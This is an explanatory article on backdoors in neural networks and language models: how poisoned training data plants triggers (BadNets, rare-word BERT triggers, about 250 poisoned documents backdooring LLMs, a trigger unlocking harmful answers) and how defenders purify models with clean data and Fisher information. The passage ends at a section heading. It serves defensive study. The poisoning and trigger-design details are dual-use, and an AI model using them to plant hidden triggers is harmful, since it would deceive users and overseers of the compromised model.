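# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks with small clean datasets and Fisher information

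## What a backdoor is and what removing one requires

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training uses labelled examples to repeatedly adjust every parameter to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a transformation of the input. On all other inputs the network works normally. The attacker might be a contractor who trains the model, someone who publishes weights for others to download, or anyone able to alter web pages that later become training data.

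Purification means repairing a backdoored network after training, usually with a small set of trusted examples. Some purification methods use Fisher information or a related Bayesian calculation to decide which parameters to change. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter.

### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked a detector for US traffic signs with three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto training images of stop signs, changed the labels of those images to "speed limit", and trained the detector on a mixture of clean and altered images without changing its architecture. The backdoored detector classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. Its average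 accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a detector trained without the altered images. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it. Most later image experiments use a simpler version of the attack, in which the attacker pastes a patch onto images from every class and gives them all the same label, so that the network assigns any image with the patch to that class.

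A network learns a backdoor through ordinary training. The patch is the one feature that all the poisoned examples share, and it predicts their label perfectly, so parameters that respond to it lower the loss. The clean examples don't counteract this because none of them contain the patch. Gu and colleagues found that some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks became active only when the trigger was present. Clean validation images don't activate those neurons, so a backdoored network passes the usual check on a newly trained model.

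Text models can be backdoored the same way, with a rare word in place of the patch. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attack on BERT, a language model that developers download and adapt to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The triggers were letter strings such as "cf". Inserting "cf" into a review that began "it takes talent to make a lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10 per cent to 100 per cent. Attackers use rare words because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and the user's own training on clean text would tend to overwrite the backdoor.

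The poison rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set. Image studies often set it at 10 per cent, which would be impractical for an attacker trying to poison a web-scale corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens (word fragments). With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

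A 13-billion-parameter model is modest in size by current standards, and gibberish is a mild harm. The same team also tested a more serious harm by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on data in which a trigger unlocked answers to harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

### The defender's position and the measures of success

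The defender has the trained network and can read and change every weight. They don't have the training set, and they don't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen output. They do have a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled examples without triggers. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) gives the clean set's usual size as 0.1 to 10 per cent of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, that is 50 to 5,000 pictures.

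Some tests use clean sets at the bottom of this range. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes a test with 100 clean examples, and *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) includes one with 50, or about five per class. The clean set is always far too small to train an accurate replacement from scratch; otherwise the defender could discard the suspect network. A few methods assume that the defender has also identified some poisoned examples, which makes the problem easier.

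Percentages of this kind do not carry over well to language models. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, so even 0.1 per cent of its data would be 260 million tokens that someone would have to verify as clean.

Researchers judge a repair by clean accuracy (ACC), which is accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Careful studies exclude inputs that already belong to the target class from the ASR. Even then, a model without a backdoor does not score zero, because it makes some mistakes. Kurita and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.2 per cent on a clean sentiment model. A good repair brings ASR down to about the level of a clean model and lowers ACC only slightly. Karim and colleagues add that it should not damage a network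 that never had a backdoor, since the defender often cannot be sure whether there is one.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, combine attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (ACC) into one score, the defense effectiveness rating. As a percentage, the rating is 50 plus half the fall in ASR minus half the fall in ACC. A repair that changes nothing therefore scores 50, which can make it look better in a table than it is.

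ASR counts only errors that produce the attacker's chosen label. If a repaired detector classifies the stop sign with the yellow square as a warning sign instead of a speed limit, its ASR is zero, but it is still wrong. Karim and colleagues define a repaired model more strictly, requiring triggered inputs to regain their correct label. Zeng and colleagues set a slightly different goal, that adding the trigger should not change the prediction. The two goals coincide wherever the network classifies the untriggered input correctly.

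A low ASR immediately after the repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that ASR rose again in purified models after further tuning designed to revive the backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning on clean data can fail

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the network, which means training it further on the clean set in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. This sometimes works. Wei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks against seven attacks common in the literature, with a poison rate of 10 per cent and a clean set of 5 per cent.

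| Attack | Trigger | ACC before → after | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small fixed patch | 91.32 → 89.96 | 95.03 → 1.48 |
| Blended | second image mixed faintly into the whole picture | 93.47 → 92.78 | 99.92 → 96.11 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the picture | 91.25 → 93.48 | 89.73 → 17.10 |
| LF | smooth low-frequency pattern | 93.19 → 92.37 | 99.28 → 78.44 |
| Input-aware | pattern generated for each picture | 90.67 → 93.12 | 98.26 → 1.72 |
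| SIG | faint sinusoidal stripes | 84.48 → 90.80 | 98.27 → 2.37 |
| SSBA | sample-specific, nearly invisible pattern | 92.88 → 92.14 | 97.86 → 74.79 |

Three of the seven backdoors survive almost intact, most likely because the network already fits the clean data. With the usual classification loss, the training signal at the network's output equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network already gives the right class a probability of 0.999, the signal has a size of about 0.001, so every parameter update is small too. The backdoor adds nothing to this signal because no clean image activates it.

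Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs (passes through the clean set). ASR fell only from 97.71 to 82.22 per cent, while ACC fell from 93.44 to 92.48 per cent. During the first batch of training, they measured the gradients reaching the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. All were very small, and they were no larger for neurons that respond to the trigger than for the rest. As expected, the weights ended up close to their starting values.

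The table fits this account fairly well. In the three cases where fine-tuning raised ACC (WaNet, Input-aware and SIG), the network still had something to learn from clean pictures, and ASR fell steeply. The Blended, LF and SSBA networks had nothing left to learn and kept their backdoors. A discrepancy between the two studies also fits. Fine-tuning removed the Input-aware backdoor from Wei and colleagues' network, which started at 90.67 per cent ACC, but left ASR at 65.85 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' network, which started at 94.03 per cent ACC. BadNets is the exception, since its backdoor vanished in both studies without any gain in accuracy. Test accuracy is also only a rough proxy for how well a network fits the clean set, so this is an untested pattern in published numbers.

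Kurita and colleagues point out that, in text models, a trigger word that never occurs in the clean set gets almost no gradient on its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that clean fine-tuning of BERT lowered the attack success rate of a trigger-word backdoor only from 98.65 to 98.60 per cent.

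Fine-tuning seems to work less well when the poison rate is low. At a rate of 1 per cent, Min and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor only from 100 per cent to 99.83. They base their explanation on two-dimensional maps of the network's internal features, where the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster at a poison rate of 10 per cent but were mixed with clean pictures of the target class at 1 per cent. They report that fine-tuning works at rates of 10 per cent and above, even against Blended and SSBA, which contradicts the table. The two studies used slightly different architectures and learning rates, and neither isolates the cause. Whether fine-tuning works evidently depends on details that a defender cannot check without knowing the trigger.

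*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports a more optimistic result, that fine-tuning with a suitable learning-rate schedule removes most backdoors. But for networks trained from scratch, its fine-tuning data are a clean version of the original training set, much more data than the defender described above has. Souly and colleagues found an intermediate result for language models in pretraining. They planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. ASR declined slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier batches.

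### Pushing the backdoor out and holding normal behaviour in place

Wei and colleagues write down what a defender who knew the trigger would do. Let C(θ) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on clean inputs, and B(θ) its loss when the inputs carry the trigger and the "correct" answer is the attacker's target. A low B means a working backdoor. The ideal repair would then

minimise C(θ) − B(θ).

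Fine-tuning minimises C alone. They measured both losses along a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights, using all the available clean samples so that a lack of data could not explain the result. At the fine-tuned weights, B was still low for three of four attacks. Further along the line, B rose sharply while C hardly changed.

They explain the rise with a second-order approximation. If θ₀ is a minimum of B, then moving a distance t in direction d changes the backdoor loss by roughly

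B(θ₀ + t·d) − B(θ₀) ≈ ½ t² dᵀHd,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of B at θ₀. The backdoor therefore weakens with the square of the distance. The argument has a gap, though. At a minimum the curvature cannot be negative, but it can be zero, and a move along a flat direction leaves the trigger working however far it goes. Distance helps only in directions that matter to the backdoor.

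A repair has to remove the backdoor while preserving the network's behaviour on clean inputs. The method that Wei and colleagues propose does the first by driving the final layer's weights as far as possible from their original values, and the second by adding a penalty whenever the clean loss exceeds a threshold. Against the Blended attack, this reduced ASR to 0.22 per cent with ACC at 92.29 per cent. When they made the penalty four times as heavy, ACC improved by half a point, but ASR went back up to 23.36 per cent. Constraining clean behaviour too weakly lowers ACC instead. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer with random weights and retrained the layers beneath it, which cut average ASR at low poison rates from 89.94 to 15.11 per cent but reduced ACC by almost three points.

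Clean data helps the defender preserve accuracy, but it reveals much less about which parameters to change to remove the backdoor. The defender can measure how strongly predictions on clean inputs depend on each parameter and protect the ones that matter. A parameter with no influence on these predictions may belong to the backdoor or do nothing, and the defender can't distinguish the two cases using clean data. The defender can safely change the parameter in either case, because changing an idle parameter does no harm. Parameters that serve both clean inputs and the trigger are harder to handle, and the tangled features at low poison rates suggest that some exist. Protecting such a parameter preserves part of the backdoor, and changing it reduces accuracy.

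The defender therefore needs something else to guide the backdoor's removal. This can be an assumption about how backdoors change the loss surface, a comparison with the weights before the attack, a search for inputs that act like triggers, or a few poisoned examples, if the defender has any.

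## How Fisher information scores each parameter

Fisher-based repairs use the clean set to score each parameter. They then hold high-scoring parameters close to their current values and let low-scoring ones change.

### The Fisher matrix and its diagonal

A classifier with parameters θ gives each possible label y of an input x a probability p(y|x, θ). A small change to parameter i changes this probability, and the derivative ∂ log p(y|x, θ)/∂θᵢ is the rate at which its logarithm changes. Let g be the list of these derivatives for all parameters. The Fisher matrix is the average of their pairwise products:

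F = E[g gᵀ].

The average is over the clean inputs and, for each input, over all labels, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns them. The definition does not use the correct labels.

The matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many to store for a modern network. Most methods therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per parameter:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x, θ)/∂θᵢ)²].

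A large Fᵢ means that a small change to parameter i noticeably changes the network's predictions on clean inputs. If Fᵢ is zero, a small change makes no difference. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that F is the matrix of second derivatives of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Moving the parameters by δ therefore shifts the predictions by about ½ δᵀFδ, or by ½ Fᵢδᵢ² if only parameter i moves. A move of 0.1 produces a shift of 0.02 if Fᵢ is 4, but only 0.00005 if Fᵢ is 0.01.

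A parameter's score therefore has to be read together with how far the parameter moves. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling all the weights into a neuron (including its bias) and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. But it divides the scores of the incoming weights by four and multiplies those of the outgoing weights by four, so comparing raw scores between layers can be misleading.

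### Estimating the scores from clean examples

The defender can estimate the diagonal in five steps:

1. Run a clean example through the network to get the probability of each label.
2. Draw one label at random according to those probabilities.
3. Compute the derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses, does this in one backward pass.
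4. Square each derivative.
5. Repeat for all the clean examples and average the squares.

A more exact version goes through every label in step 2 and weights each label's squared derivatives by that label's probability. This takes one backward pass per class for each example, which is slow when there are many classes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate in its CIFAR-10 networks. Many clean sets are at least that large, though estimates from the smallest ones are noisier.

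The defender must square the derivatives before averaging them. Suppose a parameter has a derivative of +1 on one example and −1 on another. Squaring first gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, while averaging first gives 0² = 0, which is wrong because the predictions on both examples depend on the parameter. Training settles where the gradients of different examples balance out, so averaging them over all the training data before squaring would make almost every score close to zero.

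Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found a version of this error in widely used code. The usual batch operations in PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, return gradients already combined over a batch of examples. Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, square these combined gradients, which is probably the most common way to compute the Fisher in continual-learning research. Gradients in a small batch only partly cancel, so the scores are distorted but not zero.

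### The true Fisher, the empirical Fisher and the Hessian

Many implementations use the label from the dataset at step 2 instead of drawing one from the network, which gives the empirical Fisher. Papers often call this "the Fisher" and substitute it for the Hessian of the loss, but the empirical Fisher, the true Fisher and the Hessian are different averages.

| Quantity | Averaged term | Source of the labels |
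|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | g gᵀ, the products of first derivatives of log p | the network's own probabilities |
| Empirical Fisher | g gᵀ, the products of first derivatives of log p | the data |
| Hessian of the loss | second derivatives of −log p | the data |

The true Fisher can also be written in terms of second derivatives. Differentiating −log p twice gives

−∇² log p = g gᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

When the labels are drawn from the network's own probabilities, the last term averages to the second derivative of the sum of those probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always one. The true Fisher is therefore the average curvature of −log p under the network's own labels, and it differs from the Hessian only in where the labels come from.

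A classifier with two labels and one parameter, θ, illustrates the differences. Let the probability of label 1 be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with x = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p) whichever label is correct, so the true Fisher and the Hessian are equal. The empirical Fisher is (1 − q)², where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

| Probability given to the correct label | True Fisher and Hessian | Empirical Fisher |
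|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

All three quantities shrink as the network becomes more certain of the correct label, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster. It also gives far more weight to mistakes. One example where the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.1 adds as much to the empirical Fisher as 810,000 examples where it assigns 0.999.

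The empirical and true Fisher agree on average if the network's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the network gives a label probability 0.9 on many examples, and the label is correct for 90 per cent of them. The empirical Fisher then averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the true Fisher. If the label is correct every time, the empirical Fisher is 0.01, a ninth of the true Fisher.

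According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical and true Fisher agree at the end of training only if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to find them. Deep networks usually fail the second condition because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the paper's logistic regression tests, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a model with 73 per cent accuracy whose assumptions were correct, but a poor one for models with at least 85 per cent accuracy whose assumptions were wrong. The error can affect an update's direction as well as its size. On a small housing-price dataset, rescaling the gradient with the empirical Fisher produced updates that pointed almost opposite to those from the true Fisher.

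The true Fisher and the Hessian agree under a condition that trained networks are more likely to meet. For a network with output f and a squared-error loss, the Hessian is

∑ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ∑ r ∇²f,

where r is the error on each example. The true Fisher is the first sum. The second disappears as the errors go to zero, so the two matrices converge as the fit improves. The empirical Fisher is ∑ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ, which goes to zero in the same limit.

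*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in almost all cases, and note that drawing one label per example takes no more computation than using the label in the data.

Two of the main Fisher-based backdoor repairs nevertheless use the empirical Fisher. Karim and colleagues average over the labels in the data and treat the result as a proxy for the Hessian. They justify this by the identity between the Fisher and the expected curvature, but that identity holds for labels drawn from the network. Zhang and colleagues make the same substitution when they estimate the Hessian on clean data by averaging squared gradients of the loss.

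However, the empirical Fisher can also be justified without any assumption about curvature. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from the aim of keeping the loss on each old example unchanged. If the parameters move by δ, the loss on example n changes by about gₙᵀδ, where gₙ is the gradient of that loss. Squaring this change and averaging over the examples gives δᵀMδ, where M is exactly the empirical Fisher.

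The penalty aims to keep the clean losses constant, which is reasonable for a backdoor repair. But it gives very little weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, even though later training can still worsen its predictions on them. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its error signal, which removes this imbalance. On ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, this change raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The experiment tested continual learning, where the danger is forgetting an old task, so it is unclear how much the correction would help a backdoor repair.

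### From a Gaussian posterior to a penalty

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses these scores to penalize changes to the parameters. The aim was to teach task B to a network that had already learned task A, without access to the data for A. Ordinary training on B quickly destroys the network's ability to do A. The paper derives its method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Bayes' rule. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) gives the derivation in more detail.

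The posterior p(θ|A) is the probability distribution over the parameters after taking the data for task A into account. Adding the data for task B gives

log p(θ|A, B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. The second term contains everything the task A data contribute, so a good approximation to it could replace those data.

Nobody can calculate p(θ|A) exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces its logarithm with a second-order expansion around the trained weights θ₀. Training on A has brought the network to a peak of the posterior, where the slope is zero, so the first term that depends on θ is quadratic:

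−log p(θ|A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) + constant.

Here H is the Hessian of −log p(θ|A). The expression describes a Gaussian centred on θ₀ with precision H. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the data tightly constrain parameters with high precision.

The next step replaces H with N·F, where N is the number of examples for task A. A prior distribution over the weights would add another term, which EWC leaves out. Computing F takes only first derivatives, and unlike a general Hessian, F never has negative curvature, so moving away from θ₀ can never lower the penalty. Huszár justifies the replacement by assuming near-perfect predictions on task A, but calls F the "empirical Fisher". The replacement is sound if that term means the true Fisher averaged over observed inputs, as statisticians sometimes use it. It would be a mistake in the machine-learning sense of the term, because near-perfect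 predictions make that empirical Fisher vanish.

Finally, EWC sets the off-diagonal entries of F to zero and replaces N with an adjustable strength λ. The second change gives the user some control over the Laplace approximation, which tends to understate the uncertainty when data are limited. Training on task B then minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) ∑ᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on task B. Each parameter behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffness proportional to its Fisher score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, creating new tasks by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each. When every spring had the same stiffness, the network could not learn the second task properly. With Fisher-weighted springs it learned the second task well and retained the first.

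In a backdoor repair, normal behaviour takes the place of task A, and L_B is whatever loss the defender uses to remove the backdoor. The Bayesian argument then holds only loosely, because the centre θ₀ comes from training on clean and poisoned examples together, while the precision comes from the clean set alone. Karim and colleagues use only the clean set deliberately, since their network has learned both kinds of data and scores that included the poisoned examples would protect the backdoor too. Because θ₀ was also trained on poisoned examples, it need not be a minimum of the clean loss, so the linear term that the derivation drops may not be exactly zero. It should be small in a network that fits clean data well.

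The Laplace approximation also represents the posterior only around one set of weights, and it can be badly wrong further away. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima et al., 2022), which uses similar Gaussian arithmetic to remove the influence of deleted training data, describes the approximation as highly localised. A repair that has to move parameters far may leave the region where the scores are valid.

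### A worked example

Consider one parameter whose trained value is 1. The repair pushes it towards 0, and the penalty with λ = 10 holds it at 1. The defender minimises

½ (θ − 0)² + ½ · 10 · F(θ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ + 10F(θ − 1) = 0, so

θ = 10F/(1 + 10F).

The parameter ends at 40/41 ≈ 0.976 when F = 4, at 0.5 when F = 0.1, and at 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091 when F = 0.01. In this example, λ therefore sets a soft threshold at 1/λ. Parameters with scores well above the threshold barely move, and those well below it follow the repair.

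Only the product of λ and F affects the result. If the defender switched to an estimator that made every score a hundred times smaller, the first parameter's score would be 0.04, and the parameter would fall to 0.286 unless the defender raised λ from 10 to 1,000. A published value of λ therefore means little without the exact method used to compute the Fisher information.

Van de Ven measured how much the choice of estimator affects EWC. On an easy digit benchmark, every version reached about 99 per cent accuracy at its best λ, compared with 85 per cent without EWC. But the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. The harder test divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. The results below are averages over 30 runs, each at the best λ.

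| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy (%) | Total training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 84.57 | 668 |
| One label drawn from the network | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.28 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher, squared after combining batches of 128 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No EWC penalty | 69.53 | 627 |

Even the crudest estimate provides most of the benefit. Van de Ven concludes that the exact calculation is substantially better than the rest, but the evidence for this is moderate, because the exact and empirical versions differ by 1.6 points and each average has a standard error of about 0.7. Computing the exact scores on 500 examples worked almost as well as using all the data. This result is more useful to a defender than the comparison between versions, because a clean set of that size is realistic for CIFAR-10.

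### What the score cannot show

A parameter with low Fisher information on the clean data can change with little effect on the model's predictions for that data, but it isn't necessarily poisoned. Without the first term in the worked example, only the penalty would remain, and the parameter would stay at 1 for any value of F.

If a neuron responds only to the trigger, its activity is zero on every clean input. The derivative for a weight leading out of the neuron is proportional to that activity, so the weight's Fisher score is zero whichever labels the defender draws. An idle weight gets the same score.

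A low score can also understate a weight's importance to normal behaviour. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights did less damage than noise spread evenly over all the weights, so the diagonal Fisher contains useful information about importance. But noise restricted to weights that had no effect on the output according to the Fisher, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that their method was over-confident about which parameters were unimportant.

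One likely reason is that the score describes very small changes, while noise and repairs make larger ones. Another is that the score depends on the inputs used to estimate it. If a clean set of a few hundred pictures contains no examples of an unusual kind of stop sign, the weights that recognise it can score close to zero, and the repair may damage them.

The diagonal also ignores combinations of parameters. Suppose the network's output on clean inputs depends on θ₁ + θ₂, and the trigger adds θ₁ − θ₂ to the score of the attacker's target class. If θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1, the trigger adds 2. Changing both parameters to 2 removes the backdoor without changing any prediction on clean inputs.

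In this example all four entries of the clean Fisher matrix have the same value, f. The cost of a change, δᵀFδ, depends on whether the defender uses the full matrix or its diagonal:

| Change to (θ₁, θ₂) | Effect on clean output | Cost with the full matrix | Cost with the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | none | 0 | 2f |
| (+1, +1) | increases by 2 | 4f | 2f |

The diagonal penalty discourages the change that would remove the backdoor, and it is too small for a change that damages clean predictions. The second error grows with the number of parameters. If k parameters of this kind all move by 1 in the same direction, the full penalty is k²f, while the diagonal penalty is kf. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the Hessian is diagonal and that the parameters divide into clean and poisonous dimensions, with the attack acting mainly on the poisonous ones.

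Even the full matrix wouldn't help with parameters that serve both clean inputs and the trigger, because their clean scores are high.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how common such sharing might be by comparing the Fisher matrices of two digit tasks layer by layer. When the tasks differed only in the order of the pixels in a small central square, the network used similar weights for both tasks in every layer. When almost all the pixels were in a different order, the early layers used largely separate weights, but the layers near the output still overlapped because both tasks used the same ten labels.

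A backdoor similarly links an unfamiliar input pattern to an existing label. By analogy, the weights that detect a trigger may be separate from those for clean inputs, while the weights that turn the detection into a label may be shared. This division is not a firm rule, since Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to the trigger as late as the last convolutional layer. Measuring the overlap directly would require Fisher scores on triggered inputs, which a defender can compute only after identifying some poisoned examples.

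## Resetting parameters that moved too far from their pre-trained values

A defender with an earlier copy of the network can sometimes distinguish parameters that serve the backdoor from idle ones, which isn't possible with clean data alone. Many published text models are fine-tuned versions of a public model such as BERT. If the backdoor was introduced during that fine-tuning, the defender can download the original model from its official source and measure how far each parameter has moved. Idle parameters will have hardly moved, while those that the backdoor uses will have moved further. But the parameters that learned the task will have moved too, so the defender still has to distinguish changes that serve the backdoor from changes that serve the task.

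In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, Zhang and colleagues propose Fine-purifying, which compares how far each parameter has moved with its Fisher score on clean data. The method moves parameters back towards their pre-trained values if they have moved much further than that score would predict.

### Random mixing

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, keeps a random share of the suspect weights, resets the rest to their pre-trained values, and fine-tunes the mixture on the clean set. It does not try to find the poisoned parameters. The pre-trained weights contain no backdoor, but the suspect weights contain most of what the model learned about the task. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, fine-tuning the original BERT on 64 clean sentences gave an ACC of 76.10 per cent. Fine-mixing with the same 64 sentences gave 89.53 per cent, averaged over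 seven attacks, and reduced ASR from 100 to 16.64 per cent.

These results include an extra step for word embeddings. Common words occur more often in training, so their embeddings should move further. The defender divides the distance each embedding moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text, then resets the embeddings of the 200 words with the highest ratios. In one backdoored model, the trigger word had a ratio of 0.44, while every other word had a ratio below 0.1. Fine-purifying applies similar reasoning to every parameter, using curvature instead of word frequency.

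Random mixing does worse on harder tasks. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, it left ASR at 88.71 per cent for one trigger sentence. With 512 clean examples instead of 64, ASR was still 37.75 per cent.

### The algorithm

Fine-purifying needs the pre-trained weights, the suspect weights, a clean set and a number ρ, the share of parameters that the defender assumes to be clean. It has seven steps:

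1. Subtract each pre-trained weight from the corresponding suspect weight. The difference, δᵢ, is the parameter's drift.
2. Estimate Hᵢ, the curvature of the clean loss for parameter i, with the empirical Fisher on the clean set. Do this at nine evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and combine the results with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for averaging a curve from a few of its points.
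3. Compute the ratio rᵢ = δᵢ²/Hᵢ.
4. Sort the parameters by this ratio. Provisionally treat the share ρ with the lowest ratios as clean and the rest as poisoned. The average ratios of the two groups are k_C and k_P.
5. Convert each rᵢ into pᵢ, the probability that the parameter is clean.
6. Set the parameter to wᵢ = wᵢ(initial) + pᵢδᵢ.
7. Fine-tune the whole network on the clean set.

Averaging along the line in step 2 matters because the empirical Fisher is nearly zero at the suspect weights, where the network already fits clean data well. Points on the line nearer the pre-trained weights give larger gradients.

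The formula in step 6 is a compromise between two targets. A clean parameter should keep its suspect value, w(suspect), and a poisoned one should return to its pre-trained value, w(initial). The expected squared distance from the right target is

p(w − w(suspect))² + (1 − p)(w − w(initial))²,

which is smallest at w(initial) + pδ. Fine-mixing produces the same weights on average as giving every parameter the probability ρ.

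### Why drift should follow curvature

Training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so every step combines the true gradient with some noise. Near a minimum, the variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the curvature Hᵢ. Diffusion theory describes how the noise accumulates over many steps. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and t the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). The noise adds variance to parameter i at a rate of ηHᵢ/B, while the slope of the loss pulls the parameter back towards the minimum and removes variance at a rate of 2HᵢΣᵢ, where Σᵢ is the variance so far. Solving for Σᵢ gives

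Σᵢ = (η/2B)(1 − e^(−2Hᵢt)).

When Hᵢt is small, the expected squared drift is approximately ηHᵢt/B. It is then proportional to the curvature Hᵢ, so δᵢ²/Hᵢ should have the same average for every parameter.

The approximation is good only for small Hᵢt. It is off by 1 per cent at Hᵢt = 0.01, but the actual variance is only 43 per cent of the predicted value at Hᵢt = 1 and 10 per cent at Hᵢt = 5. For large Hᵢt, the actual variance levels off at η/2B regardless of curvature, so the ratio would mostly rank parameters by how little curvature they have.

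The proof also assumes that directed movement, the part of the drift that comes from learning rather than noise, is negligible. The same step assumes that each parameter's average has already converged to its final value, which requires a large Hᵢt, so the two assumptions conflict. The conclusion may still hold, because a parameter with a small Hᵢt has moved only about a fraction Hᵢt of the way to its final value, but the proof doesn't establish this.

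Another complication is that language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so tends to even out the noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that most gradients in fine-tuning are smaller than a constant that Adam adds to the divisor, in which case Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

Poisoned parameters break the pattern because the attacker's training data and the defender's clean set have different curvatures. If λ is the poison rate, the curvature that drives the drift is

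Hᵢ(attack) = (1 − λ)Hᵢ(clean) + λHᵢ(poisoned).

The defender can measure only the clean part. Here are three invented parameters at a poison rate of 10 per cent:

| Parameter used by | H (clean) | H (poisoned) | H (attack) | H (attack) / H (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.9 |
| Trigger only | 0.01 | 9 | 0.909 | 91 |
| Both | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The expected squared drift is proportional to the fourth column, and the expected ratio to the fifth. The first two parameters drift about equally far, so drift alone doesn't distinguish them, but the ratio is a hundred times higher for the one that serves the trigger. The shared parameter's ratio is only twice that of the clean one, so Fine-purifying would probably keep it and its part of the backdoor. The theory assumes that each parameter is either clean or poisoned, so it doesn't cover shared ones.

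### The probability that a parameter is clean

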